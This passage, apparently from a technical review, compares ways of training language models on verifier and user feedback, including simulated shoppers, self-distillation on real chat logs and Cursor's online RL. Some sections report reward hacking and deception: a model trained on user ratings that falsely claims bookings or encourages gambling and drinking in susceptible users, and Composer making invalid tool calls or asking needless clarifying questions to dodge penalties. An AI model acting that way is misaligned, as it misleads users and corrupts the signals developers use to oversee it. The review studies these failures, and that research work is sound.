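| Chess, Llama 8B | SFT only | 21.5% | 97.8% |
| | RL on answers | 54.1% | 31.2% |
| | RL on answers and steps | 54.5% | 98.5% |
| Word problems, Qwen 0.6B | SFT only | 44.6% | 82.1% |
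| | RL on answers | 76.0% | 62.1% |
| | RL on answers and steps | 76.3% | 88.9% |

When rewarded only for its answers, the Llama model usually chose a move that its own estimates did not favour. Checking the steps fixed this, and on the word problems it also raised the share of correct calculations from 65.8% to 90.5%. Accuracy hardly changed, so the benefit is better reasoning, which matters to a company that wants to audit its bills or reuse the traces for SFT. The answer rewards in these experiments were reliable, so the results don't show how well step checks protect a model from wrong verdicts on its answers.

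A second model can check the reasoning steps when no program can. In *Cliff* (2026), a teacher model that also judged the reasoning agreed with the answer checker 85% to 90% of the time. In some of the disagreements, the answer was correct but the teacher rejected the reasoning. A weaker teacher agreed less often, so part of the disagreement comes from the teacher's mistakes.

Stricter checks reject more good traces. Gupta and Joshi collect error rates for several verifiers, and $J$ can be computed from these rates. The reward model in the last row was tested on a different set of answers from the other two, so the comparison is rough.

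| Verifier for mathematics | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Reward model, AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

Adding a step check can be worthwhile even if it leaves $J$ unchanged. Suppose the answer check accepts 20% of failures and rejects 10% of successes, and an independent step check accepts 30% of those accepted failures and rejects 15% of successes. Together they accept 6% of failures and reject 23.5% of successes, so $J$ is still about 0.7. There are fewer false positives, which a model may learn to exploit, and more false negatives, which mostly slow its learning.

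False negatives also do harm if they are concentrated in one kind of good trace. Before the $10 credit, the correct charges are $30 for the old plan and $20 for the new one, a total of $50. A script that checks for those two amounts would reject a trace that reaches $50 by averaging the two plan prices, although that method is sound. Kim and colleagues add the step scores to the answer reward instead of requiring every step to pass, so a trace that used an unrecognised method would lose only part of its reward.

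Rechecking rejected traces also recovers some of the loss. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Sending only the rejected answers to a small checking model raised accuracy after RL by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer.

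## Simulated users and many rounds of updating

If a company retrains its assistant every night on that day's conversations, a wrong verdict can do lasting damage. The changed assistant writes the next day's traces, which supply the next night's training text. Testing this on real customers would take months and expose them to a failing product, so researchers use simulated users. These are programs or language models that make requests and react to the results.

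### A small model that trains every night

Kongsilp ran 127 experiments of this kind, some lasting a simulated year. Most used WebShop, an artificial online shop where the model reads a request, searches, browses, and either buys something or stops after 15 steps. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how well its purchases match the requests on 50 test tasks, and buying nothing counts as 0.

Each day, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters attempts 30 tasks. A simulated shopper reacts to each attempt, and a judge decides which traces to keep. Each night, SFT updates a low-rank adapter using the kept traces and some older ones from recent days. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning with about one attempt per task.

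Kongsilp compared several judges: one that knew the true outcome, the model itself (with or without the shopper's comments), and a separate small model. The small model, called the reader here, saw the request and the shopper's reaction but not the attempt. In the table, "plain" shoppers use a fixed sentence for each outcome or stay silent. "Realistic" shoppers may also politely thank the assistant for a failure, settle for a poor result or move on without comment.

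| Judge | Shoppers | Average score on day 14 | Individual runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Plain | 63.2 | All close to the average |
| Shopper's verdict, read without error | Plain | 41.6 | Three at 54–61, two at 14–19 |
| The model itself | Plain | 27.0 | All fell after day 7 |
| The model itself, with the shopper's comments | Plain | 23.1 | All fell after day 7 |
| Reader, early version | Plain | 39.7 | Four at 34–59, one at 6 |
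| Reader, retrained | Realistic | 22.5 | Two at 55 and 57, three at 0–3 |
| Reader that first asks whether the verdict is clear | Realistic | 45.1 | Four at 53–60, one at 0 |
| No training | Plain | 14.2 | Little change |

When the model judged its own work, it averaged 55 after a week and then lost most of its gains. In five year-long runs where the model could see the shopper's comments when judging itself, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to its starting level of 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5. A year-long run that used the true outcome instead of the model's judgment stayed between 55 and 64 after the second week. Kongsilp also tried adapters designed to protect earlier learning, but they didn't stop the decline.

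### Polite thanks for failures

In one conversation, a realistic shopper asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model bought nothing, but the shopper replied, "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The retrained reader scored this as full approval with 92% confidence, so the failed attempt became training text that night.

Three of the five runs with that reader trained on one to three such failures on the first night. The next day, they scored between 0 and 3 and never recovered. A collapsed model produces almost nothing but failures, so each further mistake by the reader added another failure to the training text. By the end, failed attempts made up 96% to 100% of everything these runs had trained on.

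To fix this, Kongsilp had the reader first decide whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and score it only if it is. On recorded reactions, the new version mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for approval, compared with 15.8% for the previous version. It also recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%. One run still collapsed after the model trained on a single failure on the first night, for which the user had thanked it.

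Kongsilp built the new reader after seeing the old one fail, and its labelling guide included a reply almost identical to the shopper's thanks for the loafers, so the improvement in reading wasn't tested independently. A larger reader might not solve the problem. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled the reader's training data mistook about half of the politely unhappy replies for approval, even though it had written them.

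### How much the accepted failures explain

Kongsilp's headline statistic is a correlation of −0.81, across 97 runs, between the share of failures in a run's training text and its score on day 14. Part of this correlation is circular, because accepting failures can make a model collapse, but a collapsed model also produces only failures, which raises the share. The 25 runs judged by the true outcome also strengthen the correlation, because none had failures in its training text and all scored 60 to 63. Without them the correlation is −0.61, and among the self-judged runs alone the relationship is weak.

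The first night gives stronger evidence because the models were still about equally capable. Of the 20 runs that used a reader, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those seven scored between 0 and 3 on day 14. Of the other thirteen, twelve scored at least 28, and the remaining one, which never had any accepted traces to train on, scored 6. This is still not a randomised experiment, because the reader and the shoppers differed between groups of runs. A direct test would take a set of identical runs and add one failed trace to the first night's data in half of them.

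Single failures probably did so much damage because the models had little else to train on. Runs with a reader accepted at most six traces on the first night, whereas the experiments in which wrong traces helped used one round of training on hundreds or thousands of traces, many with sound steps.

The skill was also unusually easy to gain and lose. Before training, the model bought something on 19% of the test tasks. When its attempts were judged by their true outcome, this rose to 99% by day 14, while the average score of a purchase fell from 67 to 63. Multiplying the purchase rate by the average score gives about 13 before training and 62 after, so the rise in purchases accounts for the whole improvement. The model had mainly learned to complete a purchase, and the collapsed models had mostly stopped buying. A skill like working out a bill with a credit may be harder to learn from a few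 successes and harder to lose after one failure.

Runs judged by the true outcome also differed from the others in having no retries and no DPO. With any other judge, the model got a retry when an attempt was rejected. An accepted retry became SFT data and formed a DPO pair with the failed attempt. Some of the decline under self-judging could therefore come from DPO. The first-night comparison avoids this problem because all 20 runs had retries.

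### Customers who cannot see the result

A WebShop user knows what the assistant bought, but the simulated customers in Kongsilp's last experiment, on τ²-Bench, couldn't see the company's records. One customer asked the assistant to cancel all upcoming flights. The assistant didn't complete the task, but the customer said everything was perfect, and the reader accepted the trace with 99% confidence. The reader had interpreted the customer's reply correctly, but the customer was wrong about the flights.

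Each model worked on airline and retail tasks for 30 simulated days. Telecom tasks appeared only in the tests. The table gives the share of test tasks completed on the first and last days, averaged over three runs.

| Model and judge | Accepted traces that had succeeded | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, true outcome | 100% | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |
| 1.7B, customer's reaction | 20% | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% |
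| 0.6B, true outcome | 100% | 32% → 32% | 5% → 5% | 32% → 12% |
| 0.6B, customer's reaction | 20% | 35% → 35% | 5% → 5% | 31% → 17% |

Judging by customers' reactions did the clearest damage on airline tasks with the larger model. All three runs judged by the true outcome finished at 35%, while those judged by reactions finished at 6%, 0% and 0%. Neither setup allowed retries here, so DPO can't explain the gap. Across all three kinds of task, the larger model finished at 13% with the true outcome and 4% with reactions, but with only three runs each, that difference could be chance.

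Reactions on airline tasks were already misleading before training. The reader accepted 50% of successful conversations and 6% of failed ones on retail tasks, but 6% of successes and 30% of failures on airline tasks. The airline figures make the factor $J$ about −0.24, so RL on the same verdicts should also make the model worse. The reactions were probably misleading because some airline tasks require the assistant to refuse a request. A customer may complain when the phone company correctly refuses a refund, and say thank you when it wrongly promises one.

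### Successes that were too few or too similar

Keeping most failures out of the accepted traces didn't prevent scores from falling. Kongsilp extended the runs that used the two-question reader from 14 days to 60. The four that had avoided collapse scored 53 to 60 on day 14, 36 to 44 on day 30, and 9 to 22 on day 60, although at most 10% of their accepted traces were failures. However, these runs yielded only about two accepted traces a day, compared with about 20 when traces were judged by the true outcome.

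Nobody has explained this decline, but repetition is one possible cause. The nightly training reused a store of about 40 to 50 recent traces. At two new traces a day, each stays in the store for about three weeks, compared with about two days at 20 a day. Repeated training on a few stored successes also caused severe forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Kongsilp didn't test this explanation, but proposes limiting the true-outcome judge to two successes a day. If those runs also declined, the likely cause would be too few successes rather than the reader's errors.

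On τ²-Bench, the true-outcome runs suffered from unbalanced training data. About three quarters of the accepted traces came from airline tasks because the small models succeeded at those more often, even though the training set had more than twice as many retail tasks. The larger model's gain on airline tasks and loss on retail tasks were both within the noise, but its performance on telecom tasks fell in all six true-outcome runs. Training on correct traces can therefore narrow a model's abilities if the traces come mostly from tasks it already does well.

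For the phone company, simple billing questions could crowd out mid-month plan changes in the same way. Keeping equal numbers of successful traces from each type of question might prevent this, but Kongsilp didn't test it.

### Models trained to win approval

An assistant whose errors are never corrected may become incompetent, and it may also learn to get approval without doing the job. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over repeated rounds. In each round, simulated users rated new conversations. The researchers then trained the model with KTO, treating the highest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.

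In one setting, a user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed. The user couldn't see the tool's response and gave poor ratings when the model mentioned an error. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, to talk the user out of booking, or to carry on as if there had been no error.

In another setting, users described problems such as gambling or drinking, and only some of them rewarded the model for encouraging the habit. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to identify them from their background information and encouraged the habit only in them. In a separate test, with equal numbers of both kinds of user, it learned to tell them apart by favourite colour. A developer looking at average behaviour could easily miss harm to so few people. In tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the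 same as the original.

Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then steered users away from booking, which the filter was worse at detecting. Mixing in safety examples also had limited effect, even when they made up three quarters of the data.

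Williams and colleagues had started with SFT on only the best-rated conversations. This led to similar behavior, but training was slower and less reliable than with KTO. The comparison was preliminary, and they give no scores for it. Still, it is direct evidence that discarding badly rated traces doesn't prevent manipulation.

The settings were deliberately artificial, with a tool that never worked and users designed to reward harmful answers, so they don't show how often models in real products would learn such behavior. Kongsilp's later experiments, with a less contrived customer, found the same danger in approval from people who can't see the outcome, though the reported harm was a loss of ability rather than manipulation. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) shows that repeated SFT can work well when a program validates the traces. It also warns that when users'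 behavior determines which traces are kept, the selection acts as a hidden reward that developers may find hard to control.

### Comparisons of update methods

Kongsilp did not run RL, and suggests comparing against it on the same verified reward as a next step. Other experiments cover parts of that comparison.

Ai, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *MemoryBench*, mainly compare systems that store past conversations and look them up later. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on answers that a simulated user had liked or copied:

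| Tasks and training data | Score before SFT | Score after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Legal, 221 liked answers | 0.464 | 0.483 |
| Legal, 737 copied answers | 0.464 | 0.482 |
| Academic, 257 liked answers | 0.715 | 0.719 |
| Academic, 84 copied answers | 0.715 | 0.714 |

The gains were small or absent. One simple lookup system did better on the legal tasks, reaching 0.502 with liked conversations, but every lookup and memory system made the academic results worse. The SFT test covered one round of updating, and the comparison included no RL method.

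*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su et al., 2026) tests a more selective method on the same benchmark. A model turns each user's feedback into rules and rewrites its answer to follow them. If the rules resemble what the model would have predicted without the feedback, the developer trains an adapter with DPO and SFT on the rewritten answers. Otherwise, the developer trains a separate critic, which suggests revisions and leaves the answering model unchanged. The two cases are handled differently because unexpected feedback may contain information the model lacks or may be mistaken, and the model can't reliably tell which. The method outperformed lookup and memory systems, but this result doesn't settle the choice between SFT and RL.

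*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests RL more directly, with one user verdict per task. A small Gemma model received a stream of either 1,800 AI-research tasks or 2,000 office tasks and had to produce files such as spreadsheets and reports. After each task, a simulated user checked the files against a list of criteria and returned a score and comments.

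One method, REINFORCE++, trained directly on the single attempt and its score. The researchers' own method, self-rewarded exploration, gets more from each verdict:

1. The program saves the files as they were before the task.
2. After the user's verdict, the model makes seven more attempts in separate copies of the saved files.
3. A frozen copy of the original model turns the task, the first attempt and the user's feedback into a grading guide.
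4. The frozen copy scores each new attempt three times, and the median becomes its reward.
5. GRPO compares the seven attempts and updates the model.

The user's score helps shape the guide but is excluded from the GRPO group, because the frozen model tends to give higher scores than the user and mixing their scores would distort the advantages.

| Method | Research tasks, gain during use | Research tasks, final test | Office tasks, gain during use | Office tasks, final test |
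|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0 | 21.3 | 0 | 40.2 |
| EvoSkill, stored instructions | −1.1 | 26.9 | −6.5 | 40.9 |
| CASCADE, stored examples | +2.5 | 24.9 | +0.9 | 45.6 |
| REINFORCE++, one attempt | +5.6 | 37.0 | −0.4 | 44.5 |
| Self-rewarded exploration | +10.7 | 41.2 | +4.5 | 46.8 |

Both RL methods left the model's average on seven general tests almost unchanged. Self-rewarded exploration also beat a version of REINFORCE++ with twice as many updates, so extra training on the original attempts doesn't explain its lead. Tan and colleagues didn't test SFT on accepted traces, though a developer could use the same seven attempts and scores for rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The result therefore supports making more attempts, but it doesn't show that GRPO is the best way to learn from them.

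They also work out when imperfect self-scoring is good enough. Suppose the scores are all too high or too low by the same amount, plus an individual error of at most $\varepsilon$. Choosing the highest-scored attempt then loses at most $2\varepsilon$ compared with choosing the best one. With $K$ attempts of true quality $R_1,\dots,R_K$, the choice is better on average than a single attempt if

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(R_1,\dots,R_K)]-\mathbb{E}[R_1]>2\varepsilon$$

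If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the best of seven must beat a single attempt by more than 0.1 on average. But if the scorer can mistake a complete failure for a success, $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and the guarantee is useless.

The simulated user in these experiments was unusually well informed because it could inspect the work. A program also gave zero reward when a required file was missing or invalid. Tan and colleagues found that the model still improved when each piece of feedback had an 80% probability of being misleading. However, that test lasted only 20 training steps, and the grading guide drew on the task itself as well as the feedback. The test doesn't show how a model would change after months of thanks from customers who can't see the records.

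*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) compares SFT and GRPO on feedback from simulated conversations, but for a different task: writing descriptions that help a simulator imitate particular users. GRPO did only modestly better than the untrained model. The SFT targets were descriptions that a model had improved after reading the feedback, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

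All these results also depend on how well the simulated users stand in for people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) tested simulated customers on an earlier version of τ²-Bench and concluded that they are unreliable substitutes. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) gives an example based on a real request for a YouTube channel package, including a logo and a banner. In two replays with the same simulated user, one assistant delivered image files and the other delivered only prompts for making them. The simulated user approved of both about equally.

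## Records of real users and deployed products

Researchers can program a simulated customer to comment on every answer, but real people often leave without commenting, or complain while asking for something else. WildChat is a public collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that WildFeedback, a filtered version of WildChat, keeps only the roughly 3% of conversations in which users corrected an answer, asked for a revision or seemed dissatisfied.

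### Rereading an answer with the user's reply in view

When a user points out a mistake, a model can often correct it within the same conversation. The next customer gets no benefit, because the weights haven't changed. Kleine Buening and colleagues turn the user's reply into an update by self-distillation, in which the model serves as its own teacher:

1. The program takes one answer from a stored conversation, together with everything before it and the user's next message.
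2. It gives the model the same conversation again and adds the user's next message as a hint about what the answer should look like.
3. The model doesn't write a new answer. The program only computes how probable each token of the original answer is with the hint and without it.
4. The difference between the two log-probabilities becomes that token's advantage.

In symbols,

$$A_i=\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

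where $p_i$ is the probability of token number $i$ of the answer, given the conversation and the answer's earlier tokens, and $q_i$ is the probability of the same token when the model also sees the user's reply.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

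| Token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.82 | +0.02 |
| the comma | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.34 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |

Nearly all the penalty falls on the comma, where the answer should have stopped. "YES" was fine, and its probability stays the same. A single score for the whole answer would have treated both tokens alike.

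The same calculation could locate the mistake in the $60 bill. If the customer writes that the assistant added the credit instead of subtracting it, the words where the assistant adds the credit become much less probable, while the account lookup stays about as probable as before. The complaint then works much like feedback on each step, without anyone having labelled the steps.

If the customer writes only that the total is wrong, the model has to find the error itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied how specific the feedback was on a sample of their planted errors. Their small model repaired 49.2% of the answers with no feedback, 59.5% when told only that something was wrong, 65.9% when told what the problem was, and 80.8% when given the fix.

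Self-distillation shares features with both RL and SFT. Like RL, it multiplies the gradient for each token by a signed advantage, so it can make the model's own words less likely. But it needs no reward, verifier or group of rollouts, so it can train on a single conversation with a single reply, which GRPO cannot. The advantage, averaged over the tokens the model might write at a given point, equals minus the KL divergence between the model's ordinary predictions and its predictions with the hint. Training therefore moves the ordinary predictions toward those made with the hint. SFT also trains toward a target, but its target is one fixed text instead of a probability for every possible token.

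The quality of the training target depends on the user's reply. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions about users and models, the average advantage of a whole answer equals the user's satisfaction with it, minus a normalising term. A customer who politely thanks the assistant for a failure would therefore tend to reinforce the failure. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method can't distinguish a well-meant reply from an attempt to steer the model. Irrelevant replies do less harm. When a user followed up a request for an email by asking for 27 × 4, the advantages were close to zero throughout. In other such cases they were occasionally slightly positive, so a change of subject can slightly reinforce the previous answer.

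### Training on 14,000 real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on the 14,000 WildFeedback conversations that contain at least one follow-up message, which gave about 50,000 answers with replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written those answers, so the data were off-policy for the models being trained. Correcting exactly for this mismatch would require the probabilities that the original models assigned to their own tokens, which the logs don't include. The researchers did not correct for it.

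The table shows results for two of the four models. AlpacaEval measures how often a judging model prefers a model's answers over a fixed set of reference answers, with a correction for length. IFEval tests whether answers follow explicit instructions, and the ArenaHard column covers difficult mathematics and programming requests.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval | IFEval | ArenaHard | MMLU-Pro |
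|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation on WildFeedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation on random WildChat conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, self-distillation on WildFeedback | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT on the logged answers | 18.9 | 73.2 | 3.1 | 51.2 |

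Most of the gains are small. The 8-billion-parameter model's gain of 1.1 points on IFEval amounts to about six of the test's 541 prompts. The 4-billion-parameter model gained much more on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on ArenaHard. Two Olmo models with 7 billion parameters gained about 1 point on AlpacaEval. But all four models improved on both AlpacaEval and IFEval, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Training on random conversations helped less than training on selected ones but did little damage.

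The SFT run in the last row did very badly, but it trained on every logged answer, whether or not the user was satisfied with it. Users expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the WildFeedback conversations, and many of the answers came from models older and weaker than Qwen3-4B. Kleine Buening and colleagues included the run only to check that self-distillation wasn't in effect imitating the logged answers. A test of rejection-sampling fine-tuning would keep only the answers that users accepted, preferably ones written by the model in training. The study also had no RL baseline with a reward computed from the replies.

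In a separate experiment with simulated users, the method quickly learned one user's taste for short, casual answers. After 50 interactions, a judging model preferred the trained model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time. Adapting this quickly is useful in a personal assistant but could be a fault in a model that serves everybody. In another of the researchers' examples, a user asks for a more formal version of an email, and informal words such as "Hey" get large negative advantages, although many other users would want them.

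### Corrections for everyone and requests from one person

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to separate the parts of a reply before training on them. Their system, SLIFT, has the model split each reply into single points and sort each point by comparing it with the original request. Let $V$ be the set of all answers that would fully satisfy the request.

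- A point is a Fix if every answer in $V$ already has the property it asks for.
- It is a Spec if only some of the answers in $V$ have that property.
- It is Null if it conflicts with the request, is too vague to act on, or asks for something else.

A phone customer might write, "The credit should come off the bill. Put the total first next time. And when does my contract end?" Every correct answer subtracts the credit, so the first point is a Fix. An answer can be correct without putting the total first, so the second is a Spec. The third is Null because it is a new question.

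SLIFT trains two low-rank adapters. The first learns from the Fixes by self-distillation, with an extra penalty for drifting from the original model. The second learns from the Specs by SFT. It reads a request and a draft answer and decides whether to keep the draft or suggest a revision. If it suggests one, the first adapter rewrites the draft.

Li and colleagues compared SLIFT with other training methods on MemoryBench, whose users are simulated. The logs contain no target answers, so the researchers constructed pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. SFT trained on the better answers and DPO on both. The scores are averages over five runs.

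| Training | Qwen3-8B | Ministral 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| DPO on constructed pairs | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| SFT on the better answers | 48.6 | 49.3 |
| Self-distillation from the whole reply | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| SLIFT, first adapter only | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| SLIFT, both adapters | 55.9 | 53.2 |

Training on this feedback with SFT, DPO or plain self-distillation left scores within about 1.5 points of the untrained model's. Sorting the feedback first made more difference than the choice among these three methods. The comparison did not include RL with a reward computed from the feedback.

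They then trained on 15,000 real replies from WildFB, another collection drawn from WildChat. No other training method matched SLIFT consistently across the simulated and real data, but the improvements from real feedback were modest. The next table splits the Ministral model's gains between the two adapters, in percentage points.

| Test | Gain from the first adapter | Further gain from the second |
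|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +1.4 | +2.4 |
| AlpacaEval | +0.5 | +2.1 |
| Win rate against the logged answers | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | −0.1 | 0.0 |

On IFEval and AlpacaEval, most of the gain came from the second adapter, which reviews every draft and led to a rewrite of about one in eight answers. SFT, DPO and self-distillation answered in a single pass. The first column is therefore the better one for comparing training methods alone, and there the effect of 15,000 real replies is at most 1.4 points.

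SLIFT scored lower on IFEval when Li and colleagues removed the parts that limit what it learns. When they sent the Specs through the first adapter as well, making them part of the model's default behavior, the score fell from 69.7% to 67.6%. When they trained the second adapter only on drafts that needed a change, the score fell to 57.6%, below the untrained model's 65.9%. Without examples of drafts to leave alone, the adapter tended to interfere with answers that already followed their instructions.

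### How usable real feedback is

Li and colleagues also compared simulated feedback with real feedback. They had a stronger model check whether each reply was about the answer, identified a real fault in it, was specific, and could be acted on. Among first replies, 97.0% passed all four checks in tasks with simulated users, compared with 50.4% in tasks with real users, or 54.0% after adjusting for the different kinds of task. Experiments with simulated users therefore probably overstate what a company could learn from the same number of real complaints.

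Even a usable reply may not justify changing the model for everyone. Qwen3-8B classified 19.4% of the points it extracted from the real replies as Fixes, 42.9% as Specs and 37.7% as Null. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a much higher share, 47.9%, relevant to all users, but they counted whole pieces of negative feedback, while Li and colleagues counted separate points under a stricter rule. Both studies' figures depend on how a model interpreted the replies.

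Some feedback that looks like noise may be information that the judging model lacks. Yuhan Liu and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite answers with and without the user's feedback, and a reward model scored the versions without feedback higher. Don-Yehiya and colleagues later ran a similar comparison and checked whether each revision addressed the user's complaint. On real conversations, their larger model did so in 70% of cases without seeing the feedback and 89% with it, and their smaller model did so in 26% and 53%. Yet when only the revision with feedback addressed the complaint, a judging model preferred it just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

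A further test on planted errors suggests why. The larger model judged pairs of revisions in which only one had repaired the error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time for errors it could repair without feedback, and 72.2% for errors it could repair only with feedback. Revisions made without feedback also changed style more and substance less, and the judges tended to favour style.

The results on planted errors are more reliable because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. On real conversations, a revision counted as successful if it did what the user had asked. That is easier for a model that has read the request, and a revision that followed a mistaken request would also count. Human labels of success agreed with the model's only slightly better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. Don-Yehiya and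 colleagues also trained no models, so they showed that real feedback contains useful information but not which update method extracts it best.

That finding complicates the training results because AlpacaEval relies on a judging model. If such judges overlook corrections they could not have made themselves, the test may understate what a model learned from its users. It may also reward a change of tone that no user asked for. A phone company can avoid both problems by grading answers with its billing script.

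### Cursor's two-hour and five-hour cycles

Companies with many users can watch what people do with an answer instead of interpreting what they write about it. Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the prediction or keeps typing to ignore it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Tab's model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

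Tab has to learn when to make no suggestion at all. Suppose the company wants a suggestion to appear only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the length of the suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code.

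Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on accepted suggestions would not teach a model when to suggest nothing. A user can't accept a suggestion that never appeared, so the training set would contain no examples of suggesting nothing, and SFT would make suggestions more likely everywhere. The developer would have to add those examples by some other rule. The older alternative is to leave the model unchanged and filter its output. In 2022, for example, GitHub's Copilot used a small separate model that scored each suggestion and hid the low-scoring ones.

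The Tab model that Cursor trained in this way makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. Nearly all the benefit came from making fewer unwanted suggestions. If users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, the number they rejected would fall from 75 to about 54.

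Cursor takes one and a half to two hours to release a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next update. It works this quickly because the policy gradient requires samples from the current model. A company that grades outputs with its own script can generate and grade such samples at any time. Cursor relies on feedback from users, who can judge only the suggestions they see, so it has to release each updated model to get feedback on it.

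Cursor uses a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' behavior into rewards, updates all the weights, and runs a set of tests. If the tests show no serious decline, it releases the new version.

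Jackson and colleagues give two reasons for training on data from the current version, or one very close to it. The rewards are so noisy that even on-policy training needs very large batches, and older data would make learning harder still. Older data would also raise the risk of pushing a behavior beyond the point where it helps. In a comparison between groups of users, called an A/B test, a version of Composer 1.5 trained in this way gave these changes:

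| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Learning from users is only part of Cursor's training process. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further training on a large body of code, then a short stage of SFT, then large-scale RL in simulated coding sessions. Simulation allows several rollouts of each task, as in GRPO. Cursor leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because it magnifies trivial differences between rollouts when all of them are equally correct. During RL, accuracy over several attempts rose along with average accuracy, without the loss of variety that other researchers have measured. This may be partly because Cursor never trains on the same task twice in this stage.

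### Failures that training ignored

Jackson and colleagues also describe two ways in which Composer earned better rewards without doing better work. Both involve a response that escaped punishment.

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and some of these calls are invalid. At first, Cursor discarded every example with an invalid call. Composer then began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never earned a negative reward.

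An example that the developer leaves out has the same effect as one with an advantage of zero. On a task that usually goes badly, zero is better than the average attempt, so the omitted behavior gains probability as training pushes the ordinary failures down. To see the size of the effect, suppose that on a hard task the model succeeds 10% of the time, fails after valid calls 70% of the time, and makes a broken call 20% of the time. Successes earn 1 and failures earn −1, and the baseline is zero because the rewards average out to zero over all tasks. In a simple policy with one adjustable score per behavior, the average pushes on the three scores are:

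| Treatment of broken calls | Success | Failure after valid calls | Broken call |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL, broken calls discarded | +0.16 | −0.28 | +0.12 |
| RL, broken calls counted as failures | +0.18 | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| Training on successes only | +0.09 | −0.07 | −0.02 |

In the first row, training reinforces the broken call almost as strongly as a success. To remedy this, Cursor counted broken calls as failures, as in the second row.

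The third row corresponds to rejection-sampling fine-tuning with fresh samples, which discards even more data than Cursor did but avoids this problem because it ignores all failures, including broken calls. The problem arises when training penalizes some failures and ignores others, and the model's own behavior determines which are ignored. A developer who runs RL can safely drop an example because a server crashed, but dropping examples because the model's output was malformed, too long or hard to grade can teach the model to avoid the penalty by producing such output.

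Some developers exclude rollouts that exceed the maximum length from training because the model was cut off before finishing. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites one group that found this made outputs grow too long too quickly. Cursor saw no benefit from it in small tests and kept the overlong rollouts in training.

Composer's other exploit was to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Tab similarly earns zero for showing nothing, which is the right choice when a suggestion would probably fail. But nothing in Composer's reward ever made it worthwhile to stop asking and do the work, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling if Cursor hadn't noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. SFT could have the same problem if the developer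 stored every response that drew no complaint, because users rarely complain about a clarifying question.

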